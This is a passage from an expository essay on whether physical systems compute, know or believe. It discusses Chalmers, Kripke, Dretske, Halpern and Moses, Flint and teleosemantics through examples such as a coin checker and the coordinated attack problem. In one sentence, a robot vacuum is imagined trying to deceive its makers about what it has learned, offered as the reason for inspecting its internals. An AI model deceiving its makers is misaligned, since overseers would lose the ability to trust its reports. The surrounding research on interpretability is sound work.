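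A fake could pass the test if every part recorded the previous contents of all the parts. With three parts, each record would triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps it would be 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) times as long. Chalmers points out that such an object would soon be larger than the known universe. He admits that it would still satisfy his definition, though he thinks it shouldn't, and leaves the fix for future work. He also worries that the definition is too strict in tying each value to a fixed region, since a computer with virtual memory can store the same value in different places at different times, but neither problem implies that a rock has beliefs.

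Bishop disputes that unused possibilities should matter. In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), he defends the claim that over a finite period every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a given program, which is weaker than Putnam's claim. He argues that if going through the sequence makes a computer conscious, it makes a rock conscious too. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) still uses this argument against computational theories of consciousness.

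It would be odd if a feeling you have now depended on an inactive connection in your brain, but less odd if a belief did. Part of believing that the fridge is empty is that you would look elsewhere if you wanted milk, even if you never want any. So a functionalist about belief can require that a system would behave in certain ways in situations that never arise, whatever the right theory of feelings turns out to be.

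### How complicated a translation may be

Researchers who study neural networks face a practical version of Putnam's problem, because they want to know which algorithm a trained network has learned. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose a definition of implementation that develops Chalmers's. Let L be the physical device and H the program. An intervention i is a deliberate change to the device, such as fixing the value of one part. The translation τ turns states of the device into states of the program, and ω turns interventions on the device into interventions on the program. The device implements the program if, for every intervention i that ω covers:

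τ(result of running L after i) = result of running H after ω(i)

For a device to count as running a program, we must get the same answer whether we change the device and translate the result into the program's terms, or translate the change first and then run the program. This requirement excludes Putnam's original rock, because nobody could change the rock and get the results the program would give.

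But much depends on which translations we allow. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, any neural network matches any algorithm if the translation can be as complicated as we like. One assumption is that different inputs always leave the network in different internal states, which is very close to Chalmers's record of inputs. They also tested untrained language models with random settings on the task of working out which person in a sentence receives something. They swapped in internal activity from other sentences and checked whether the output changed as it would if the model were running a chosen algorithm. With a sufficiently flexible translation, it did so 100 per cent of the time, although the models couldn't do the task.

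Chalmers's rule about separate regions would forbid many of these translations, because they can mix all the neurons in a layer. But there is evidence that real networks spread information across many neurons, so a researcher who imposed the rule could miss the algorithm a network was using. Sutter and colleagues report that the problem doesn't arise if translations have to be linear. But some networks seem to store information non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. So the complaint about unnatural states, which Chalmers set aside, is still important.

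Anderson and Piccinini offered one possible restriction in 2024, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. A device's physical state should give no more information about the course of the computation than the program's state does. The warming rock fails this test because its exact temperature shows whether the current 0 is the first or the second. An object with a clock and a dial would fail for the same reason. The restriction seems a good way to exclude physical states that contain a hidden history of the run.

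### One gate, two truth tables

None of this excludes every rival description. Electronic circuits contain gates, which are small components whose output voltage depends on their input voltages. Suppose a gate's output is high only when both its inputs are high. Whether it computes AND or OR depends on which voltage counts as 1:

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
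|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Low, high | Low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| High, low | Low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The third column is the truth table for AND, and the fourth is the truth table for OR with its rows in a different order. Both descriptions are correct about what the gate would do with any pair of inputs, so both pass Chalmers's test. The two translations are equally complicated. Searle reports that Ned Block, who used such gates as an example, said that 1 is only "conventionally" assigned to a certain voltage.

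The physics still rules out a great deal. We can choose separately for each of the three wires whether high means 1 or 0, which gives eight labellings and eight different functions. There are sixteen functions from two binary inputs to one binary output, and no labelling gives any of the other eight. For example, we can't relabel this gate so that it computes "exactly one input is 1". The choice between AND and OR is therefore very different from the freedom that Putnam claimed for the rock.

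Suppose the coin checker contains this gate. One input is high when the object's weight is in range, the other is high when its diameter is in range, and a high output causes the machine to accept the object. If high means 1, the checker accepts an object when its weight and diameter are both right, and if high means 0, it rejects an object when either is wrong. These describe the same policy. The choice of what high means doesn't affect a definition like Lewis's, because it gives the causes and effects of Q in terms of objects and acceptance rather than 0s and 1s.

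The choice matters more to someone who thinks a belief is a purely computational state, whatever the computer's inputs and outputs are connected to. One response is that what the voltages represent determines what the gate computes. Shagrir defends a view of this general kind in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, on which laptops and nervous systems compute partly because their states have meaning. If he is right, it would be circular to explain what a belief represents by saying which computation it belongs to. A mechanistic definition would first need another account of representation.

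Shagrir also argues that current theories of implementation allow one system to implement several complex automata at once. If implementing the right automaton were enough for a mind, such a system could have several minds. Chalmers accepts something like this for a powerful computer running two intelligent programs. It is harder to accept when the two minds come from two ways of labelling a single process.

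### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's argument starts from the fact that a machine has done only a finite number of calculations. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, retells Kripke's example of a person who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57. But suppose that by "plus" he had always meant "quus", where x quus y is the sum of x and y if both are below 57, and otherwise 5. All his earlier answers fit quus as well as plus, and if he had meant quus, he should now say 5. The problem is to find a fact about him that makes 125 the right answer.

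Kripke applied the argument to machines in a 1984 lecture, which *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) explains using a transcript. A physical machine has limited memory, so there are numbers it can't handle. For example, a calculator that stores numbers as eight binary digits can't hold anything above 255, and if it drops the extra digit it will give 44 for 200 + 100. We could say that it is adding and has run out of room, or that it is correctly computing a different function that starts again from zero after 255.

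Machines also break. Suppose an adding machine gives 125 for 68 + 57 on Monday, and by Friday a worn gear makes it give 5. If it is supposed to add, it has broken, but if it is supposed to compute quus, it was broken on Monday and now gives the right answer. A physicist could describe the gear completely without deciding which function the machine is supposed to compute. According to Burgess, Kripke's crucial point is that "malfunctioning" isn't a physical property of the machine by itself. A machine malfunctions relative to a program, so we would already need to know which program it is running to say whether it has malfunctioned.

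A natural reply is that the program depends on the machine's dispositions, meaning what it would do with any numbers we gave it. This handles quus if an intact machine would give 125 for 68 + 57 whether or not anyone had ever tried it. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists three problems that Kripke raised for dispositions:

- Dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that any machine would wear out before it finished reading them.
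- Errors can be systematic. Someone who always forgets to carry is disposed to give wrong answers, and he is still trying to add.
- A disposition is a fact about what someone would say, and meaning plus is supposed to settle what he should say.

We could instead ask what the machine would do if it had unlimited memory and never malfunctioned, but this is circular because what counts as a malfunction depends on which program the machine is running. Stabler (1987) argues in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* that a minor addition to the standard account of computing avoids this circularity.

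Looking inside a machine can help show whether it computes addition or quus. A typical binary adder is a row of similar units, each of which adds two digits and a carry. To compute quus, a machine would need a further part that compared the inputs with 57, and an engineer could check for one. This check doesn't help if the deviant function departs from addition only for numbers too large for the machine to hold, because no part would ever have to make the comparison. Kripke objected to appealing to the simplicity of addition. He said that nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that relying on a human measure could be circular. Followers of Lewis say instead that some distinctions are built into nature, regardless of what humans find simple. Burgess responds to this suggestion with disbelief.

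For most purposes, it hardly matters what a calculator is computing for numbers too large for it to hold. The worn gear is a more serious problem because it affects ordinary sums. After the gear wears, the machine has the parts and dispositions of one that gives 5, and nothing in its present physics makes 125 the answer it should have given.

We normally settle which program a device runs by asking what its designer intended. In reply, Kripke imagined a machine that "just fell from the sky" and so had no designer. Human brains have no human designer either. Even when a device has a designer, relying on the designer's intentions raises the same problem as relying on what the coin checker's owner wants. We could ask the users instead, but Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, asks which user gets to decide.

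### Piccinini's account

Gualtiero Piccinini tries to build the difference between working and malfunctioning into the definition of computation. On his mechanistic account, a computing system is a mechanism whose parts have functions, and one of the system's functions is to process inputs and internal states according to a rule. The rule depends only on certain differences between those states, so the same computation could run on gears or transistors. In *Does Computation Require Representation?* (2015), he says that even sophisticated mapping accounts imply that everything computes. His account excludes rocks because their parts aren't organised to perform functions.

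Piccinini's account also allows for miscomputation. Suppose a computer's program is meant to compute f, but a fault makes the computer output something else. On a purely causal account, the computer has successfully computed some other function, g, whereas on Piccinini's account it has failed to compute f. Engineers would also call this a failure, and it is the judgement we wanted about the worn gear.

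The account depends on parts having functions, meaning things they are supposed to do. Burgess objects that "function" can mean either what a thing does or what it is for. He thinks a Darwinian can say that the heart pumps blood but not that it is for pumping blood. Piccinini offers a theory of functions for organisms and artefacts, and other philosophers derive functions from natural selection. If any such theory works without mentioning anyone's intentions, Kripke is wrong to say that a machine from the sky could malfunction only relative to a program we choose. For example, a part's history could make it defective even if nobody had ever looked at it.

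That wouldn't settle every choice of program. A gate whose function is to produce a high output only when both inputs are high can still be called an AND gate or an OR gate, depending on whether high voltage stands for 1 or 0. A defender could say that these are two names for one computation, since both describe the same response to the same physical differences. A history of successful sums also wouldn't favour addition over a function that differs from it only for numbers nobody has ever used.

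Suppose the coin checker's function is to accept quarters, which it identifies by measuring weight and diameter. If a weak spring makes it accept discs that are too light, it miscomputes. But when it accepts a slug with the weight and diameter of a quarter, every part has worked as it should and the computation is correct. So if Q is a false belief in that case, the error must lie in how Q relates to the object in the slot.

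## Knowledge defined by how a machine's state depends on the world

A checker that works perfectly still enters Q for some slugs, so whether it knows what is in the slot seems to depend on how closely Q correlates with quarters. We can measure this correlation without deciding which program the checker runs or what its parts are for. Tree rings similarly carry information about a tree's age whether or not anyone counts them. Some philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define knowledge in terms of such correlations.

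### Probability and information

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a signal carries the information that F only if the probability of F is 1 given the signal and less than 1 without it. (Dretske also allowed for what the receiver already knows, which we can ignore for a coin checker.) On his account, someone knows that F if the information that F causes their belief that F.

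Given Q, the probability that there is a quarter in the slot is 890/900, or 98.9 per cent. So Q doesn't carry the information that there is a quarter, and the checker doesn't know that there is a quarter even on the 890 occasions when there is one.

A threshold below 1 would cause two problems, even though a threshold of 1 seems harsh on a device that is right nearly 99 per cent of the time. Suppose the threshold were 95 per cent. If ten similar machines were all in state Q and their errors were independent, the chance that all ten held quarters would be only about 89 per cent. For each machine, we would have information that it held a quarter, but we would have no information that all ten did. Dretske also wanted information to survive copying. If a lamp carries the information that the checker is in Q, and Q carries the information that there is a quarter, then the lamp should also carry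 the information that there is a quarter. With a threshold below 1, small errors at each step can add up until that information is lost.

Mutual information, a measure from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, allows for degrees. It is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For the checker, the calculation goes as follows:

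- Before the measurement, the chance of a quarter is 0.9, so the uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits.
- After Q, the chance of a quarter is 890/900, and the same formula gives about 0.088 bits.
- After a rejection, the chance of a quarter is 0.1, which gives 0.469 bits again. We are as unsure as we were at the start, though we would now bet on a slug.
- Q occurs nine times in ten, so the average uncertainty left over is 0.9 × 0.088 + 0.1 × 0.469 ≈ 0.126 bits.
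- The mutual information is therefore 0.469 − 0.126 ≈ 0.34 bits, out of a possible 0.47.

Mutual information is correctly zero for a machine that accepts everything, even though such a machine would be right 900 times in 1,000. However, it is an average over many occasions, so it can't show whether the checker knows something on a particular one. It also doesn't determine what a state represents. If we rewired the checker to enter Q for the objects it now rejects and to reject those it now accepts, the mutual information would still be 0.34 bits.

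### Every run in which the state is the same

Computer scientists reached a condition close to Dretske's while designing networks. An engineer might reason that a computer that receives an acknowledgement knows its last packet of data arrived, so it can safely delete its copy. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, made this kind of reasoning exact.

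They call one complete history of a system a run, and they identify the system with R, the set of all its possible runs. A point (r, t) is a moment t in a run r. Write sᵢ(r, t) for the local state of component i at that point, meaning everything recorded inside it. Then component i knows φ at (r, t) if φ is true at every point where the component's local state is the same:

Kᵢφ at (r, t) ⇔ φ at every (r′, t′) in R such that sᵢ(r′, t′) = sᵢ(r, t)

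The right-hand side contains no mental words unless φ does. If φ is a statement about what another component knows, we can apply the definition again.

Halpern and Moses don't think there is a single correct definition of a processor's knowledge. The definition depends on what they call the processor's view, which can be, for example, its local state or its complete history of messages. A processor never forgets what it once knew if its view is its complete history, but it can forget if its view is its local state, because two different histories may leave it in the same state.

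*The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties* (Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, 1986) defines knowledge by the correlation between a machine's state and the state of its environment, and applies this definition to individual logic gates. The usual view, as described in Rosenschein's *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (1985), was that a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing the fact or can derive one from other stored sentences. Under the correlation definition, a robot could know that there was a wall ahead because the voltage on one of its wires was high only when there was a wall, although it stored no sentence about walls.

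This saves time as well as storage. A robot that has to deduce what to do from a large set of stored sentences may take too long to avoid the wall. *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1990) describes a program that does the deduction before the robot is switched on. The program takes a description of the robot's surroundings and of the conditions the robot should track, and produces a circuit that tracks them.

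Real sensors are rarely perfect, so Rosenschein and a visiting student, Michal Irani, developed a version that uses probabilities. They had trouble with machines that have several parts, because a condition can be very probable given the state of one part and very improbable given the states of others. In the coin checker, the right weight makes a quarter likely, but the wrong diameter makes it unlikely. Certainty doesn't have this problem, since if the weight guaranteed a quarter, no measurement of the diameter could change that. To deal with the problem, they had the designer state limits on how far some probabilities could move, given partial information about the machine's state.

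### An acknowledgement

Suppose a sender transmits one packet over an unreliable line. If it arrives, the receiver sends back an acknowledgement, which the line may also lose. Assume that the line never creates messages of its own. There are three possible runs, which end like this:

| Run | Sender's local state | Receiver's local state | Did the packet arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Line loses the packet | Sent packet, no reply | Nothing received | No |
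| 2. Line loses the acknowledgement | Sent packet, no reply | Received packet, replied | Yes |
| 3. Both messages arrive | Sent packet, got reply | Received packet, replied | Yes |

In run 2 the packet has arrived, but the sender doesn't know this, because its local state is the same as in run 1. In run 3 the sender knows, because it has a reply only if the packet arrived. In runs 2 and 3 the receiver knows it has the packet, but it doesn't know whether the sender knows that, because the receiver's state is the same in both.

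These answers seem right, and they are useful. A component's actions can depend only on its local state, so it must act the same way in every situation where that state is the same. If deleting the packet is safe only when the packet has arrived, the sender can safely delete it only when it knows, in this sense, that the packet has arrived.

### Two generals and a messenger

Halpern and Moses applied the definition to the well-known coordinated attack problem. Two generals are camped on opposite hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but if only one attacks, his division will lose. They have no prior plan and can communicate only by a messenger, who takes an hour to cross and may get lost or be captured. On this night, he gets through every time.

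General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn". A won't attack until he knows that the message arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. But B knows that A is waiting for the acknowledgement, so B won't attack until he knows that it arrived, and A has to send another message. However many messages arrive, the sender of the last one doesn't know whether it arrived.

We can prove that no better system of messages would help. If some number of messages were enough to guarantee a joint attack, there would be a smallest such number. With that number, the sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals always attack together, the other general must attack even if it didn't arrive. So the last message was unnecessary, which contradicts our having taken the smallest number. The number can't be zero either, because the generals don't attack without any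 communication.

The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This seems to require each general to learn infinitely many facts, and *Common knowledge revisited* discusses the suggestion that common knowledge is "inherently infinite". But we can define it using the table of runs. We start from the run that actually occurs, move to any other run that one of the components can't distinguish from it, and repeat the process from there. A fact is common knowledge if it is true in every run we can reach this way.

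In run 3, for example, both messages have arrived. The receiver can't distinguish run 3 from run 2, and the sender can't distinguish run 2 from run 1, in which the packet never arrived. So it isn't common knowledge in run 3 that the packet arrived, even though both computers know it. If the sender acknowledged the acknowledgement, the table would have more runs, but we could still reach run 1 in more steps.

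Halpern and Moses prove more generally that if messages may always fail to arrive, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would also have been common knowledge without any messages. Two computers with a shared clock can have common knowledge that it is five o'clock, but such messages can't give them common knowledge of an attack. Since a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge, neither general ever attacks in any system that satisfies their conditions.

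Common knowledge can matter even when everyone already knows the fact. Suppose two children, Alice and Bob, both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Both know that at least one child is muddy. But Alice thinks she may be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud, so she doesn't know that Bob knows. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks each child whether they can prove that they are muddy themselves. Both say no. Alice now reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have said yes, so she must be muddy, and Bob reasons the same way about himself. Telling each child privately wouldn't have worked, because neither would have learned anything about what the other knew.

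In practice, people and computers coordinate well enough by accepting a small risk, or by arranging that everyone will know something within a fixed time. The definition is still useful here because it lets us replace a vague worry about acknowledgements with a theorem about what machines can know. We can use that theorem to explain why adding more acknowledgements never quite solves the problem.

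### Knowing too much

Less attractively, the definition implies that a component knows every logical consequence of what it knows, which philosophers call logical omniscience. If it knows p and knows that p implies q, then p and q are both true at every point of the system where it has the same local state, so it knows q. It also knows everything that is true at all points of the system, so even a coin checker with an empty slot knows every theorem of mathematics.

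Halpern and Moses acknowledge that, on their definition, a processor can know something without being aware of it and without doing any computation to find it out. Even if a processor's view never changed, they point out, it would still know every fact that was always true of the system. So even a rock can know things under this definition. If rocks in a certain desert become hot only when the sun has been shining, a hot rock there knows that it has.

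This matters in practice for passwords. A well-designed laptop stores a scrambled version of its owner's password, called a hash, instead of the password itself, and compares it with the hash of whatever someone types. If no other permitted password has the same hash, the laptop can be in its current local state only in runs where the owner chose that password, so by this definition it knows the password. A thief who copied the hash would also know the password by this definition, though he might need billions of years to work it out. Nearly everyone would say the thief doesn't know the password, and the owner's security depends on his not knowing it.

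The definition also implies that whenever a component doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't. If the checker doesn't know that there is a quarter in the slot, it doesn't know this at any point where its local state is the same, so it knows that it doesn't know. McCarthy's thermostat, by comparison, had no beliefs about its own beliefs.

A defender could reply that this is a designer's concept of knowledge. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, call it "external" because a machine can't answer questions using what it knows in this sense. A definition that ignores computing power is also useful for proving that something is impossible. If two generals with unlimited time to think can't coordinate an attack, generals with less time can't either. But when we ask what a laptop knows, we usually want to know what it could do with the information. Halpern and Moses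 accept that some purposes require a definition that depends on computing power.

### Which runs are possible

What a component knows also depends on which runs we include in R. If R includes all 1,000 insertions from our example, the checker in state Q doesn't know that there is a quarter in the slot, because ten of the 900 objects that caused Q were slugs. Suppose an engineer leaves slugs out of R because they are rare. Every remaining point at which the checker is in Q has a quarter in the slot, so the checker now knows that there is one, although nobody has changed the checker. If quarters are the only objects that customers can insert, the checker knows that there is a quarter in the slot even when it misreads one and drops it into the return tray.

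Similarly, the sender in our network knew that its packet had arrived because we assumed that the line never creates messages of its own. If we add a run in which electrical noise produces an acknowledgement, the sender no longer knows this, even in run 3.

The effects of these assumptions can be hard to spot. Fagin and colleagues discuss a proof that two robots, Alice and Bob, can never get into a certain state. In this state, Alice doesn't know whether p is true, but she is sure that if p is true, Bob knows it, and if p is false, Bob doesn't know that it is false. The proof supposes that p is false and that Bob tells Alice he doesn't know p. Alice could then work out that p is false. But it seems impossible that the two robots could discover a fact about their surroundings just by talking when neither had any information about it to start with.

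But let p be "the line between us is working". Alice sends "Hello", and Bob gets it. Bob knows that the line is working, but Alice doesn't know whether her message arrived. She does know that if the line is down, Bob can't tell, because for all he knows she sent nothing. So Alice is in the state that the proof ruled out. The proof assumed that p doesn't affect whether messages get through.

Ideally, physics would determine which runs count in a mechanistic definition. If every physically possible run counts, the checker would know almost nothing about what was in the slot, because a stray current could put it into Q when the slot is empty. If only what actually happens counts, a component in a state that occurred just once would know everything that was true at that moment. Putnam's rock, which is never in exactly the same state twice, would then always know everything.

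The right set of runs is presumably somewhere in between, perhaps those that could occur under normal conditions. Dretske argued similarly that a voltmeter carries information about a voltage even though a broken spring could have moved its needle to the same place, because we take the meter's good condition for granted. This is sensible, but somebody has to decide which conditions are normal. An engineer can state his assumptions and conclude that if there are no slugs, the checker knows. It is much harder to say what makes one set of assumptions correct when there is no engineer.

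### Flint's four proposals

Alex Flint, an independent AI safety researcher, tried to define knowledge without relying on a modeller's assumptions about which parts of a system know things. In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, Flint (2021) imagines a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside, and asks what it would mean, at the level of physics, for knowledge to accumulate in one region of it. The definition can't assume that the region contains an agent or a computer.

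Flint wanted a definition of knowledge that could be applied to a machine's internals. Someone who trains a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, might want to know whether it has learned a lot about the psychology of the people whose home it cleans, and asking it won't help if it is trying to deceive its makers. Flint tried four definitions and rejected them all.

His first proposal was that a region gains knowledge as it comes to resemble its surroundings. A ship's chart, for example, looks more like the coast as the crew fill it in. But a computer can store the same chart as a file, and its memory cells look nothing like the coast.

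The second proposal used mutual information, which doesn't require resemblance. If we ran the system many times with different coasts, the computer's memory would vary with the coast, however it stored the chart. But many other objects also have mutual information with their surroundings. Light from the Earth constantly makes tiny changes to the surface of an orbiting rock, so the rock acquires an enormous amount of mutual information with human affairs. One reader accepted that the rock has all this knowledge, but that answer doesn't help someone who is worried about what his vacuum cleaner knows.

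To exclude the rock, Flint's third proposal counted only information in a "digital abstraction layer". This is a way of grouping a system's physical states so that we can predict the next group from the current one without knowing the finer details. The 0s and 1s in a computer's memory are an example, since each covers many arrangements of electrons. The marks that light leaves on a rock don't seem to form groups of this kind. A counterexample to the proposal is a computer that records everything its camera sees, which has more mutual information with its surroundings than a person who forgets most of what he sees but learns how things work. Thinking about old observations cannot increase mutual information with the environment. If the vacuum cleaner turned a year of video into a theory of human psychology, its mutual information with the household would stay the same or fall, even though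 it would pose a much greater risk to its owner.

The fourth proposal, in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), ties knowledge to use. Flint suggests measuring an agent's knowledge of its environment by how much worse it does when that environment is suddenly swapped for another. He imagines a self-driving go-kart that plans each turn from what its camera sees. Just as it enters a right turn, we freeze the world and swap in a left turn. The go-kart takes the left turn worse than if it had approached it normally, because it has already committed to going right. A simpler go-kart that drives straight until it hits a wall does no worse after the swap, even if it has been recording video.

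The coin checker has some knowledge by this test. If we wait until it is in state Q and then replace the quarter with a slug, it accepts the slug every time, whereas it rejects 90% of slugs when it measures them first. This result seems right, because measuring the first object causes the checker to wrongly accept the second.

Flint rejected this proposal using the example of a ship that makes an accurate map of a coast and then sinks before anybody uses the map. Nobody's actions depended on the map, yet the crew surely learned something about the coast. This is the weakest of his four counterexamples. His test already relies on what would happen in situations that never arise, since nobody really swaps the turns on a racetrack. We could also ask how the crew would have used their map if the ship had survived. In a discussion of the sequence, Flint replied by supposing that the ship was certain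 to sink. But that doesn't change how the crew would have used the map if the ship had survived, just as a glass that is certain never to be dropped is still fragile.

The map is a harder case without the crew, because a map floating away in a bottle will never do anything by itself. Charlie Steiner commented on Flint's post that we count maps as knowledge because we expect someone to be able to read them, so a definition would have to describe the possible readers as well as the map. That would be acceptable if we already had a mechanistic account of readers. The test also depends on measuring performance, and a go-kart performs well or badly only relative to a goal. Flint's fourth proposal therefore needs a definition of goals, as functional definitions of belief did.

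### Whether knowledge is belief plus something else

Of these definitions of a machine's knowledge, only Dretske's begins by defining belief. The traditional analysis starts with belief and adds truth and justification. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier argued that justified true belief isn't enough for knowledge. In one of his cases, Smith has applied for a job and has strong evidence that another applicant, Jones, will get it. Smith has also counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. Smith is right only by luck, like Dharmottara's travellers at the mirage.

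The same thing can happen to a computer. Suppose the sender's packet arrives, the line loses the real acknowledgement, and noise produces an identical one. The sender deletes its copy, and no harm is done, but only by luck. The local-state definition correctly implies that the sender doesn't know the packet arrived, because there is another run in which noise produces the same acknowledgement after the line has lost the packet.

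In 1994 the philosopher Linda Zagzebski gave a general method for constructing Gettier cases. It starts with any condition meant to turn true belief into knowledge, and finds a case where a belief meets the condition but is false. It then changes the story so that the belief is true by luck. The method works whenever the condition leaves room for error. The local-state definition leaves none, so it avoids the problem, but for the same reason the checker fails to know about 890 real quarters. A definition that counted the checker as knowing in those cases would have to deal with Gettier cases.

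We could try to combine the advantages of both approaches by saying that a machine knows p if it has a state with the functional role of believing p, and p is true wherever the machine's local state is the same. Then the coin checker wouldn't know Fermat's Last Theorem, and the thief wouldn't know the password, because he has no state that would lead him to type it.

But the combined definition fails for mathematics. Suppose a machine believes that 8,633 isn't prime because it guesses "not prime" for every number it is given. Since 8,633 is 89 × 97, the belief is true in every run, so under the definition the machine knows it. Dretske's condition is too strict. The probability that 8,633 isn't prime was always 1, so no signal can carry that information, and under his condition nobody could ever learn it.

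Timothy Williamson thinks projects of this kind are mistaken. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he argues that knowing is a mental state in its own right and that we can't analyse it as belief plus further conditions. In his analogy, everything red is coloured, but the only condition we could add to "coloured" to get "red" is being red. He also argues that knowledge explains some actions better than true belief does. A burglar spends all night searching a house because he knows there is a diamond in it. If he had merely had a true belief, based on a false tip that the diamond was under the bed, he might have looked there and gone home.

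The burglar example isn't decisive, since a firmly held belief with plenty of evidence behind it could also keep him searching. But decades of failed analyses of knowledge give Williamson's view some support. Like his view, the local-state definition doesn't build knowledge out of belief. But it implies that any component that knows something also knows that it knows it, whereas Williamson argues that people can know things without being in a position to know that they know them.

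Even if knowledge doesn't have to be built out of belief, a definition of knowledge can't replace one of belief, because a component can believe something false but can't know it. Halpern and Moses also give a more general definition, which assigns each processor a set of facts that it "believes", some of which may be false. They require only that the set depend on the processor's history. So someone still has to stipulate the content of Q, as under McCarthy's rule.

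## How a physical state can be false

If Q meant whatever causes it, nobody would have to stipulate its content, but it would then mean "quarter or slug of the right size" and would never be false. We could excuse any mistake this way. If a man sees a cow in the fog and thinks it is a horse, we could say that his thought meant "horse or cow in the fog" and that he was right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is an "or" statement. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), which applies philosophical theories of representation to neural networks, lists it among the problems any such theory has to solve.

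Saying that a state is about its most common cause gives the right answer for the checker, since 890 of the 900 objects are quarters, but the wrong answer for a rabbit that bolts at every rustle in the grass. Perhaps only one rustle in twenty comes from a fox, but bolting needlessly does the rabbit little harm, and failing to bolt could kill it. The wind is the most common cause of its alarm, yet the alarm is presumably about predators. Dretske's definition of information doesn't explain false signals either, because a signal can carry the information that there is a quarter only when there is one.

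### Function and magnetic bacteria

Dretske later suggested that a state can be false because it has the function of carrying some information and sometimes fails to carry it. When a short circuit rings a doorbell, the ring doesn't carry the information that somebody is pressing the button. But the bell is there to carry that information, so the ring is a false alarm. The doorbell has this function only because people assigned it, though, and Dretske wanted functions that didn't depend on anyone's purposes.

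He considered some marine bacteria that can't survive in oxygen-rich water. They contain tiny magnetic particles, which line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes down towards the north, so bacteria that swim north along it also swim down, away from the oxygen near the surface. If a biologist holds a bar magnet near them the wrong way round, they swim up and die. We would naturally say that the magnet misled them about where the safe water was.

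But this assumes that the particles have the function of indicating safe water. Perhaps their function is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, and safe water usually happens to lie that way. The bar magnet changes the local field, so on this description the particles are working correctly and the bacteria are just unlucky. Dretske saw that an appeal to function doesn't solve the problem if we can always describe the function so that the state never fails.

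He thought that learning could make the difference, and argued roughly as follows:

1. Suppose an animal has an internal state that makes it flee, and either a predator's smell or its silhouette can cause this state. The state can't mean just that the smell is present, because the silhouette causes it too.
2. It could still mean "smell or silhouette", which would never be false.
3. Now suppose that the animal can learn. After a few bad experiences the predator's call also causes the state, and later some other sign may do so. The list of stimuli keeps changing, but they all still indicate the predator. So the state means that a predator is near, and a harmless silhouette can make it false.

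The coin checker doesn't learn, so this argument gives Q no content of its own. Fodor objected that the argument needs a sharp line between the period when the animal is learning what the state means and the period when the state can be false. Also, if the animal had met a harmless silhouette during the learning period, the silhouette would have caused the state, so perhaps the animal learned "predator or harmless silhouette" all along.

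The account also gives innate states no content. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest without having learned anything about eggs. If someone put a pebble in the nest and the cuckoo pushed that out too, most people would call it a mistake. Dretske accepted this consequence and denied that there are innate beliefs.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor wanted to explain error without mentioning functions. His idea was that mistakes depend on correct uses in a way that correct uses don't depend on mistakes. A cow in the fog makes a man think "horse" only because horses make him think "horse". But if he became better at recognising cows, horses would still make him think it. So if A and B both cause a state, the state means A rather than B when:

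- B wouldn't cause the state if A didn't, but
- A would still cause the state if B didn't.

This looks promising for the coin checker, since slugs seem to cause Q only because quarters do. If an engineer stopped quarters from causing Q by changing the accepted weight, slugs of the same weight would stop causing it too. But he could exclude only the slugs by adding a sensor that tests the metal.

But he could also set that sensor to reject the metal in quarters and accept the metal in slugs, so that slugs caused Q and quarters didn't. Nothing in the machine makes one change more relevant than the other. Quarters and slugs both cause Q because they have the right weight and diameter, so if either causal link depends on another, it depends on discs of that size causing Q. Fodor's test therefore favours the reading "disc of the right size", on which the ten slugs aren't errors. We could restore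 the asymmetry by pointing out that an owner would soon replace a checker that rejected quarters, but then the content of Q would depend on what the owner wants.

Dennett raised a similar doubt about people, asking why the man's thought should mean "horse" and not "horse or other animal that looks like one". Fodor needs a way to choose which imaginary changes count, and it is hard to see how he could do so without considering what the thought is for.

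### What selection favoured

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander accept that content depends on what a state is for, and they use natural selection to explain what it is for. Their approach, called teleosemantics, relies on a theory of biological functions that *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes as the dominant one. For example, hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping blood is their function, because past hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping blood, and that is why there are still hearts.

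We can extend this to representations. Some cells in the visual cortex, a part of the brain that processes sight, become active when an edge is in view. Animals with such cells did better because the cells' activity matched real edges and the rest of the brain used that activity to find things such as food. So the cells' function is to detect edges. Kanizsa's triangle, an optical illusion, activates them where there is no edge, so they misrepresent what is there.

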